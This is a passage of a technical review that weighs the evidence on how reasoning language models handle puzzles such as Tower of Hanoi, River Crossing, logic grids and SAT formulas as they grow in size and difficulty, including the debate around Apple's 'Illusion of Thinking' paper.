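In another test, the team put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The team had expected the algorithm to help a lot, because following a method should take much less work than inventing one.

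Putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt is a fair test of whether a model can carry out a procedure, since the algorithm determines every move. A critic had pointed out that the models had probably already learned the method and so gained nothing from reading it. Shojaee and colleagues answered with the result for Checker Jumping, where the method is less familiar. But the Checker Jumping algorithm in their prompt is a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and backs up at dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do all the searching. Failure on Checker Jumping is therefore weak evidence that a model can't follow instructions.

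The simulator also recorded where each answer first went wrong. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move around move 100 of 1,023. With eight disks, the first error came between moves 40 and 50 of 255. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11.

The Hanoi figures don't fit a constant error rate. One mistake every 45 moves would spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, yet Claude solved five disks almost every time. The early moves in a larger puzzle are also no harder, because the shortest eight-disk solution begins by moving the top five disks out of the way. Its first 31 moves are therefore a five-disk solution, apart from the names of the pegs. Similarly, the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are exactly the moves for ten disks, yet Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.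 Some of this difference may be chance, because the position of a random mistake varies a lot between runs. But Claude seems to have handled the same moves worse when they belonged to a larger puzzle.

### Whether the answers were too long

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared on 10 June 2025. Lawsen argued that Apple had mistaken limits on output length for limits on reasoning. According to the reply, Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed an error in River Crossing, while the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

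Lawsen later called the comment a joke filled with errors, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he realised he'd "messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality, so readers couldn't recognise the satire. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment on these grounds. But an argument written as a joke can still be correct, and Kellogg noted that the comment was right about real problems in Apple's paper.

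The length objection rests on the number of tokens a full solution takes. Each move in Apple's format names a disk and two pegs, which takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution for n disks takes about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
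| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

Apple's prompt also told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that writes the list once while reasoning and again as its answer has room for at most 11 disks. Failures at 13 or more disks are therefore no evidence about reasoning, and Apple removed those sizes from the revised version of its paper.

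The objection doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where 25 full lists would fit. An early version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models repeat the whole list at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short anyway, citing a model output posted on Twitter that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". Apple's record of first errors is a good answer to this, because a list that only stops early contains no wrong moves, whereas the answers in Apple's study typically went wrong within the first fifth of the solution.

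Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen gives no success rates and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is more useful to someone who needs the moves, since a computer will run it without mistakes. But it is short and standard, and the models had probably seen it in training. Writing it doesn't test whether a model can carry out thousands of dependent steps itself.

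The Decoder quotes a broader objection from researcher Lawrence Chan, who asked why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT give it a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure. That is a sound reason to test the models without tools, but the results therefore don't apply to systems that can run code.

A smaller complaint, from Lawsen's comment, was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt in Apple's revised version asks only for a sequence of moves.

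### Crossings that nobody could make

Apple's River Crossing test did include impossible puzzles. If the boat holds k people, the puzzle has a solution when k is at least 4 or when there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit for a three-person boat is five pairs. Apple tested six or more pairs with a three-person boat and marked every answer as a failure. The correct answer was that no solution exists, but the simulator accepted only a list of moves, so that answer could not be marked correct. Lawsen asserts in the comment that models lost marks for recognising the impossible cases, but gives no example of a model doing so.

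The revised study stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion stands, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. This is a good answer for those models. But the three-pair puzzle, though small, used a boat for two, and by the same rule three pairs is the most that such a boat can get across.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten trials per setting. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Even in 2025, then, not all reasoning models shared that failure.

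Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes only a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is on the other side. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout, so the routine never breaks the rule. For 100 pairs, it takes 197 crossings, close to the figure of up to 200 that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give. The result shows that a reasoning model could write out about 200 correct moves, at least when they follow a repeating pattern, but it is a weak test of handling constraints.

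The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where Gemini used the most tokens and had its lowest success rates, especially with five pairs. The paper's abstract mentions only the success on large crossings, so on its own it gives too favourable an impression.

### Tower of Hanoi in batches

To test the length objection directly, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position that the previous batch had reached, so no single answer came near the output limit. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. In another version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. They did worse, and began to have trouble at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

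Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, since output length can't be the cause. Their case against output length is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the structure is to blame, because batches don't prevent occasional mistakes, and one wrong move among the 255 still ruins the run. Batches may even make the task harder, because the familiar algorithm starts from a full tower, and a model given only a position from the middle of the solution has to work out which part of the algorithm it has reached.

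Splitting up a task can work much better than this. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called MAKER divided tasks among many narrowly focused agents and completed runs of a million steps.

### A cliff or a slope

Apple's results and the batch experiment leave two explanations for the failures at eight disks. The models may lack a method that works at that size, or they may have one but make too many small mistakes carrying it out.

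*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests execution alone by giving models the plan and the knowledge they need. It reports that larger models could execute many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but thinking reduced it and also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn.

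That is some of the clearest evidence in this dispute that reasoning models have a benefit. It doesn't contradict the finding by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that supplying the algorithm failed to help. Both groups found that having the right procedure isn't enough for a model to carry it out correctly many times in a row. They disagree over whether this is a failure of reasoning. The Apple group counts it as one because their idea of reasoning includes following logical steps consistently.

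Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied how accuracy declines as tasks get longer. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking on. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write the first c moves of the ten-disk solution. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number when written in binary. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the last 1 is third from the right and the third-smallest disk moves. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not have worked.

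Accuracy fell steeply as c grew, as it had in Apple's experiment, although the models didn't need to work out a method. Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small inaccuracies in the model's attention. In their account, these inaccuracies build up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. If errors can go in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

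a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. The table compares this curve with p^n, the formula for independent mistakes. The value of r is 0.0001, chosen for illustration, and p is set so that both curves agree at 100 moves.

| Moves | Build-up of errors | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
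| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

In the middle column, accuracy stays close to perfect and then falls from 98% to 6% with only three extra disks, which would look like a cliff on a graph by number of disks. The same pattern would explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be almost perfect at five disks and fail at eight. However, Raju and Netrapalli found that the assumption of independent mistakes did not fit their data well, so the p^n calculation is only a rough guide for real models.

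A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism is right, since other explanations could produce similar curves. A version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model switched between methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt required a single method, the formula worked.

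A multiplication test provides better support. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit and should make it easier for attention to find the right digit. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. If Flash had lacked a method for multiplying, the labels would probably not have helped so much.

Apple had tested one kind of random error by running R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. R1 then failed every time at eight disks, whereas it had succeeded 18% of the time with the usual randomness, so the random choice of tokens was not the main cause of the collapse. This result does not rule out Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because in their account the error arises before the model picks a token, and the most probable token can itself be wrong.

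### Tests on newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are now old models. In the post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critic of Apple's paper warned against treating such failures as permanent and noted that many problems found in earlier sceptical papers seem to have shrunk as models grew.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the approach with nine puzzles, each at five or six levels of difficulty. They tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and, for comparison with Apple's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro answered correctly about 80% of the time overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 failed at much lower difficulty on many of the puzzles.

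No model was best on every puzzle. On satisfiability problems, GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to the sixth, while most of the others failed from the third. On Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro failed at level 4, which only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, though it failed early on other puzzles. In Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed even the first level, which was meant to check that models understood the rules. The required format, a string of 81 characters, may explain this result more than the puzzle's difficulty does.

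Utsho and colleagues describe the decline as an abrupt collapse, but their method can't distinguish an abrupt decline from a gradual one. They define the collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. They also expect a gradual decline from models that really follow an algorithm and an abrupt one from models that match patterns. Their own calculation for Tower of Hanoi contradicts this, since it shows that a small, constant error rate is enough to cause a sharp drop.

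All six models reasoned before answering, so that study can't show what reasoning adds. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a task that requires following links between items to work out which belong to the same group. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 got much worse as the problems grew. Gemini 3 Flash held up better, with an error rate of about 22% at size 144. At the same size, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking had error rates of only about 1%.

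The difference was just as clear with longer chains of links. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking ran into what the paper calls a "One-Hop Limit", while an updated R1 kept its error rate below 1%. R1's errors increased slowly with chain length, which fits a build-up of mistakes better than a sudden loss of ability. The task is simple, but it is close to the path-finding problems for which theory predicts that written steps should matter.

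*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, also succeed on Blocks World tasks, and that Gemini 3 Pro still performed at a high level when the researchers disguised the problem. These tasks differ from Apple's, so the result doesn't give a new collapse point for Apple's puzzle. None of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well solve larger puzzles.

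### Size and difficulty

If a simulator checks every answer, testing a model on puzzles of rising size shows how large a puzzle it can solve, and how often. Finding the cause of a failure takes a further experiment, such as supplying the method or shortening the answer. The number of moves at which a model fails on one kind of puzzle is also a poor guide to when it will fail on another. In Apple's study, reasoning models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed around 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed around ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing examples in training.

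A larger version of the same puzzle can be easier than a smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with five pairs and a boat for three than with 100 pairs and a boat for four, because the smaller puzzle has very few valid solutions and leaves little room for error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to random satisfiability problems, which are hardest near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable cases. A test of constraint solving therefore has to control both the puzzle's size and how tightly the rules restrict the answer.

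## Satisfiability and logic-grid tests with measured difficulty

Random satisfiability formulas let researchers set a problem's size and tightness separately by choosing the number of variables and the number of clauses. A solver then finds the right answer and records how much searching it took. Logic grids work in much the same way, with houses and clues in place of variables and clauses. On both kinds of problem, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 did far better than standard models where guessing doesn't work. The tests also showed how well a model can score on satisfiability just by answering "satisfiable" every time.

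### Why random formulas are hardest near 4.27 clauses per variable

To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and negates each one with a coin flip. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so any given assignment has a 7/8 chance of satisfying it. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has, on average,

2^n × (7/8)^m

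satisfying assignments. For 100 variables and 427 clauses, that is about 220,000. Yet roughly half of these formulas have no satisfying assignment at all, because formulas with unusually many solutions pull the average up. The average drops below one only at about 5.19 clauses per variable. In large formulas, the real switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable comes earlier, at a ratio of about 4.27.

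Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that hard problems occur at boundaries like this in many types of problem. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found an easy-hard-easy pattern in random 3-SAT, with the peak in difficulty at about 4.3 clauses per variable.

The pattern follows from how a solver tries values and backtracks. When there are few clauses per variable, many assignments work and the solver soon finds one. When there are many clauses per variable, almost any choice leads to a contradiction within a few steps, so the solver spends little time on dead ends. Near the boundary there are few solutions or none, and a bad early choice may not cause a contradiction until the solver has set many more variables. The solver then has to search most of the possibilities below that choice before it can rule the choice out.

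The usual figure of 4.267 for the random 3-SAT threshold comes from a statistical-physics calculation in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, by Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) puts the threshold at 4.262 or lower, based on simulations and one unproved assumption. It also states that nobody has proved why difficulty peaks at the threshold. The solutions split into separate clusters, which is a popular explanation, but they also do so in XOR-SAT, a related problem that has a fast algorithm.

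Tests of language models don't need the boundary ratio to three decimal places. Formula size matters more, because the boundary is sharp only in large formulas. With ten variables, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas overlap across a wide range of ratios.

### R1 in the hard region

Hazra and colleagues used that overlap to define the hard region in their April 2025 study. They generated about 5,000 formulas with up to ten variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and checked the answers with MiniSat, a conventional solver.

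Most of the tests presented the formula as a food order. Each variable was a dish and each clause was one person's preferences. Someone who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model had to list which dishes to order and which to leave out so that everyone was satisfied, or return two empty lists if that was impossible. In an easier version, the model only had to determine whether a suitable order existed.

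When they had to produce the order, the standard models did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help there. R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the standard models were in the easy regions. V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them comes from R1's training and the long reasoning chains it produces as a result.

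A standard model can do well in both easy regions without much searching. At low ratios, a large share of all assignments work. At high ratios, the formula is long and nearly always unsatisfiable, so "no solution" is a safe answer to a long prompt. Neither shortcut works in the hard region between them. Many formulas there are unsatisfiable, though, and a model that always answered "no solution" would probably have scored above 10%, so the standard models must mostly have proposed orders that left somebody dissatisfied.

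Hazra and colleagues tested this account by counting the solutions to each formula. A random guess has a 3 in 1,024 chance of satisfying a ten-variable formula with three solutions. The standard models did better on formulas with more solutions, even within one region. R1's accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions, as one would expect from a systematic search.

R1 was still unreliable. In the hard region, it was good at recognising that a formula was satisfiable but often failed to find an assignment that satisfied it. On 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, the two easier types of formula, R1 was almost perfect, while the standard models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT boundary of one clause per variable.

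R1's answers also grew longer as the formulas grew, while the standard models' answers stayed about the same length. Hazra and colleagues connect R1's longer answers to theoretical results showing that a transformer can solve more kinds of problem when it writes more chain-of-thought steps.

All of these formulas were tiny. A computer can test 1,024 assignments in a fraction of a second, and conventional solvers handle thousands of variables. The "hard" formulas were only hard for their size. The study is good evidence that R1 searched for solutions while the standard models guessed, but it doesn't show how large a formula R1 could solve this way.

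### Logic grids

Logic grids provide a more direct comparison, because each puzzle has exactly one solution and a model has to write out all of it. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 puzzles for *ZebraLogic*, each with two to six houses and two to six properties per house. Their program filled in a grid at random, listed clues that were true of it, and removed clues one at a time as long as a solver confirmed that only one solution remained. They counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

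Lin and colleagues measured a puzzle's difficulty by the size of its search space and by the number of conflicts the Z3 solver hits, averaged over 32 runs. With N houses and M properties, each property can be arranged in N! orders, which gives (N!)^M combinations, or about 8 million for four houses and five properties. A conflict is a contradiction that forces the solver to back up. A puzzle with a huge search space may cause no conflicts if each clue settles a cell and leads straight to the next.

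| Model | Under 1,000 combinations | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
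| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |

The first three are reasoning models and the other three are standard models. The two groups are fairly close on the smallest puzzles. On puzzles with between a million and 10 billion combinations, o1 solved more than 75% and the best standard model solved 4%. The overall scores depend on the mix of puzzle sizes, and 60% of the puzzles have fewer than a million combinations.

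Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and took the best result, which gives it an advantage in the comparison with R1. That advantage can't explain o1's lead over the standard models. Even with three independent tries at each puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have risen from 4% to at most about 12%.

R1 has a different advantage, since its training included Zebra-type puzzles. Its score shows what training and a long chain of thought can achieve on a familiar type of problem, but may be a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar types.

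Making a standard model larger helped little on the big puzzles. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters solved 81% of the smallest puzzles and the 8-billion-parameter version solved 39%, but both scored zero on puzzles with more than 10 billion possible combinations.

Repeated attempts helped more, provided that the correct answer could be identified among them. With 128 attempts per puzzle and a selector that always chose a correct answer if there was one, GPT-4o scored 69.1%, close to o1-preview. A majority vote over the same attempts scored only 37.6%. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answer raised its score from 31.7% to 33.0%, but a second round of checking lowered it to 32.1%.

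o1-preview solved more puzzles than GPT-4o even when GPT-4o used more tokens. GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens per answer, and o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens, so 32 attempts by GPT-4o used about three times as many tokens as one by o1-preview. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the 32 attempts was correct, GPT-4o solved 60.3% of the puzzles, against 71.4% for o1-preview, and 2.5% of the largest ones, against 17.0%. Apple's researchers also found that reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles when both kinds of model had equal token budgets.

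o1-preview also wrote more on harder puzzles, at a rate of roughly 400 hidden tokens per Z3 conflict up to about 20 conflicts. Above 30, the amount levelled off, while the puzzles went on getting harder.

These results are for models from 2024 and the very beginning of 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that the best score on the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, set by o3-mini at high effort, a model from January 2025. At least one model released in the following 17 months could likely beat that score, so the leaderboard probably lacks the newer models.

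*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 varieties of pencil puzzle, which are grid puzzles solved on paper. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, o3 solved 3.0%, and scores rose sharply from about November 2025. o1 had solved 81% of the ZebraLogic grids but scored zero or nearly zero here, so a high score on one kind of constraint puzzle evidently didn't carry over to others.

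### Pairs of formulas that differ by one edit

A yes-or-no question about satisfiability is easier to guess correctly than the solution to a logic grid. This affected the results in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026), which gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables. At 3.5 clauses per variable, where every formula in the test was satisfiable, most models were nearly always right. At 5.0 and above, where almost none were satisfiable, most models' accuracy fell towards zero, because they strongly favoured the answer "satisfiable" at every ratio. GPT-5 and o1 were much more accurate at the high ratios, although o1 favoured "unsatisfiable" and did worse on the satisfiable formulas.

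To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one unsatisfiable and one satisfiable. They took an unsatisfiable formula with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable and made one small edit, negating a literal (a variable or its negation), swapping one variable for another or deleting a clause, until MiniSat confirmed that the result was satisfiable. For example, changing the last clause of the five-clause formula in this report's first section from (not z) to (z) makes it satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same length and ratio of clauses to variables, so a model can't use either to tell which formula is satisfiable.

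A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both formulas correctly. Zhang and colleagues call the share of pairs it gets right the Accurate Differentiation Rate. If y(F) is the model's verdict on formula F, and there are M pairs,

ADR = (number of pairs with y(F_sat) = "satisfiable" and y(F_unsat) = "unsatisfiable") / M.

Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but an ADR of 0%, while flipping a fair coin gives an ADR of 25%. In general, a model that answers "satisfiable" with probability q, whatever the formula, gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right. If q is 80%, its ADR is 16%, although its accuracy is still 50%.

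| Model | 3-SAT pairs | 2-SAT pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% at 25 variables; 35% at 50, where only about 20% of runs finished | High throughout, from 10 to 50 variables |
| o1 | Above the standard models, but with accuracy near 50% from 25 variables on | Very high, even on the largest formulas |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | Above the standard models, but with accuracy near 50% from 25 variables on | Near-perfect on small formulas, with a dip at 25 variables |
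| Claude Opus 4 | Early collapse, with a strong bias towards "satisfiable" | Almost complete failure beyond 10 variables |

There were 70 pairs at each size, so GPT-5's 79% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Its 35% at 50 variables is much less certain. Most runs at that size timed out, and the score must exclude them, because 35% is more than the share of runs that finished. If this test also used 70 pairs, the score is based on at most about 14 of them. A user who needs an answer would count a timeout as a failure, which puts GPT-5's success rate at that size far below 35%.

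Once problems reached 25 variables, the standard models typically had an ADR below 20%, which a biased guesser could match. The reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5's accuracy stayed clearly above chance.

Comparing 2-SAT with 3-SAT helps show why a model fails, because the two tasks look almost the same on the page. A model that handles 50 variables in 2-SAT can read and keep track of a long list of clauses, so its failure on 3-SAT suggests that it has trouble with the search. Claude Opus 4 failed at both. It is a hybrid model that Zhang and colleagues don't list with the reasoning-oriented models, so its result isn't evidence about what it could do with a long chain of reasoning.

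The prompt asked for a step-by-step method but also told the model to output only the verdict, two counts of search steps and any satisfying values, "with no extra explanation". A reasoning model can work through the problem before it starts its answer, but a standard model that follows the instruction can't write out its steps. The test therefore comes close to comparing reasoning with direct answers, and the standard models might have done better if they had been allowed to show their working.

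ADR is also lower than accuracy because it requires two correct answers instead of one. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 had 77% accuracy on graph colouring but an ADR of 60%, which they take as a sign that ordinary scores overstate reasoning. However, independent mistakes on the two halves of each pair would produce about the same drop, since 0.77 squared is 0.59. ADR is good for detecting guessing, but a moderate gap between ADR and accuracy doesn't mean that a model is using shortcuts.

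Zhang and colleagues also converted the formulas into Vertex Cover, an equivalent problem that asks whether a limited number of points can touch every line in a graph. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Its skill may depend on the form of the problem, but size could also explain the drop, since the textbook conversion turns 25 variables and 94 clauses into a graph with more than 300 points.

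### Formulas that are hard for a solver

Hazra and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and many others use a solver's effort to measure difficulty, but the same problems may not be hard for a language model. In random formulas, the solver's effort varies with the number of clauses per variable, so a model that responds only to the clause count could produce the same accuracy curve as one that searches for a solution.

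*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separates difficulty for solvers from difficulty for models, using formulas about odd and even numbers. Each formula describes a network of points joined by lines, with a switch on each line. A rule at each point requires the number of its lines switched on to be either odd or even. Every line has two ends, so the counts at all the points add up to an even total. If the rules require an odd count at an odd number of points, they can't all hold, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

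The shape of the network determines how hard this is for a solver. On a ladder, with two rails and rungs, the solver can work from one end to the other. On an expander, a network so well connected that it has no narrow place to cut, every proof of the type these solvers build is exponentially long. Both kinds of formula have about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three variables in a clause. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many conflicts on the expanders as on the ladders, on average.

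Verma gave 243 formulas to three standard models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3). The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict, next to the median number of conflicts for Glucose at about 24 variables.

| Formulas | Right answer | Glucose conflicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
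| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, 6 clauses per variable | Unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, 3 clauses per variable | Satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two models did better on the ladders, by 20 and 17 points, and Llama 4 did better on the expanders, by 32. The pooled difference was 1.7 points, well within what chance could produce. Of the three kinds of unsatisfiable formula, the random ones were the easiest for Glucose but the hardest for Llama 4 and Mistral.

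The 51-fold gap makes this result sound stronger than it is. Verma measured accuracy only at 12 to 30 variables, because the models fail almost completely on larger formulas. At 12 to 24 variables, the expanders caused only three to four times as many conflicts as the ladders. A modest difference in solver effort therefore didn't predict these models' verdicts, but nobody knows whether a 51-fold difference would for a model that could handle the larger formulas where it occurs.

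The verdicts themselves also reveal little about solving. When every formula in a family is unsatisfiable, a model's accuracy on it is simply how often it answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4's 53% on expanders and 0% on random formulas may reflect how the two kinds look, with no attempt to solve either. (Mistral's low score on satisfiable formulas has another cause, as it gave no verdict on 58% of them.)

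A formula's difficulty also depends on the method of proof, and a model need not use the solver's method. Anyone who notices that the total is odd can prove in two sentences that an expander formula of any size is unsatisfiable.

Verma's second experiment used the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. It is a standard example in textbooks and research papers, which usually number the variables in a regular order. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which changes neither the logic nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 was correct on all five original formulas but on only about 7% of the shuffled versions. Llama 4 was wrong on every original and correct on at most 7% of the shuffled versions.

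Llama 3.3 had probably recognised the formula from its usual layout. A further test weakly supports this. Verma made satisfiable formulas that resemble the pigeonhole one, and Llama 3.3 wrongly labelled 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size. The experiment shows that a perfect score on a famous formula can disappear when the names change, but it covers only five base formulas and two models, so it can't show how common such recognition is.

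The accuracy results cover no reasoning models. Verma excluded gpt-oss-120b from the main analysis, under a rule fixed beforehand, because it failed to give a readable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas. Verma also excluded a second reasoning model, a distilled version of R1, which gave no verdict on 73%.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, a third reasoning model, answered often enough for Verma to study its token use. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of about 10,000 on ladders and 8,400 on expanders, so it wrote more on the formulas that are easier for a solver. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it used more tokens on expanders, but the difference could have been due to chance. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, all 28 runs that produced a verdict reached the smaller limit, and accuracy was under 4%, compared with 100% on the satisfiable ones.

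This result may not contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that o1-preview wrote more as conflicts increased, because their harder puzzles were also bigger and had more clues. o1-preview may have been responding to size, which is almost constant in Verma's formulas. *Beyond Clause Count*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jiang and Cai, found that formulas of this odd-and-even type can differ a lot in difficulty for language models even when they have the same number of clauses. Those formulas also differed in number of variables and clause length, so proof length is only one possible cause.

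### Right verdicts with wrong assignments

A formula's structure can also make it difficult, even without heavy search. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, ICML, July 2026) used only 2-SAT, which a conventional algorithm solves in time proportional to the formula's length, so heavy search can't explain a model's failures. The paper reports results for ten models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. It describes all ten as reasoning models, but at least one, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, is a standard model, which makes it a useful comparison.

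The formulas come in families, each of which requires a particular skill. In one family, every formula is unsatisfiable because a chain of implications leads from some statement to its opposite and back again. A model has to follow the whole loop to see this. In another family, every formula is satisfiable. A few variables are free, and each of the others must either equal one of the free variables or be its opposite. A model can solve the formula by choosing any values for the free variables, then copying or flipping them to fill in the rest. Each link takes two clauses, so 50 clauses link 25 variables to the free ones.

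Programs turned the clauses into sentences such as "either A is on the Red team or B is on the Blue team". A model that answered "yes, there is a solution" also had to write one out, and a program checked it. The table gives the results for the family with free variables. Each cell shows the share of correct verdicts, followed by the share of valid assignments.

| Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ 32B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
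|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% / 2% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 83% |
| 20 | 97% / 0% | 87% / 43% | 100% / 63% | 100% / 50% |
| 50 | 93% / 0% | 83% / 2% | 98% / 8% | 100% / 8% |

On the small formulas, Llama 3.3 judged satisfiability about as accurately as the three reasoning models. But it found almost no valid assignments, whereas the reasoning models found one more than 80% of the time. At 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B judged every formula correctly but found a valid assignment for only one in twelve. A correct "satisfiable" verdict is therefore poor evidence that a model has found a valid assignment.

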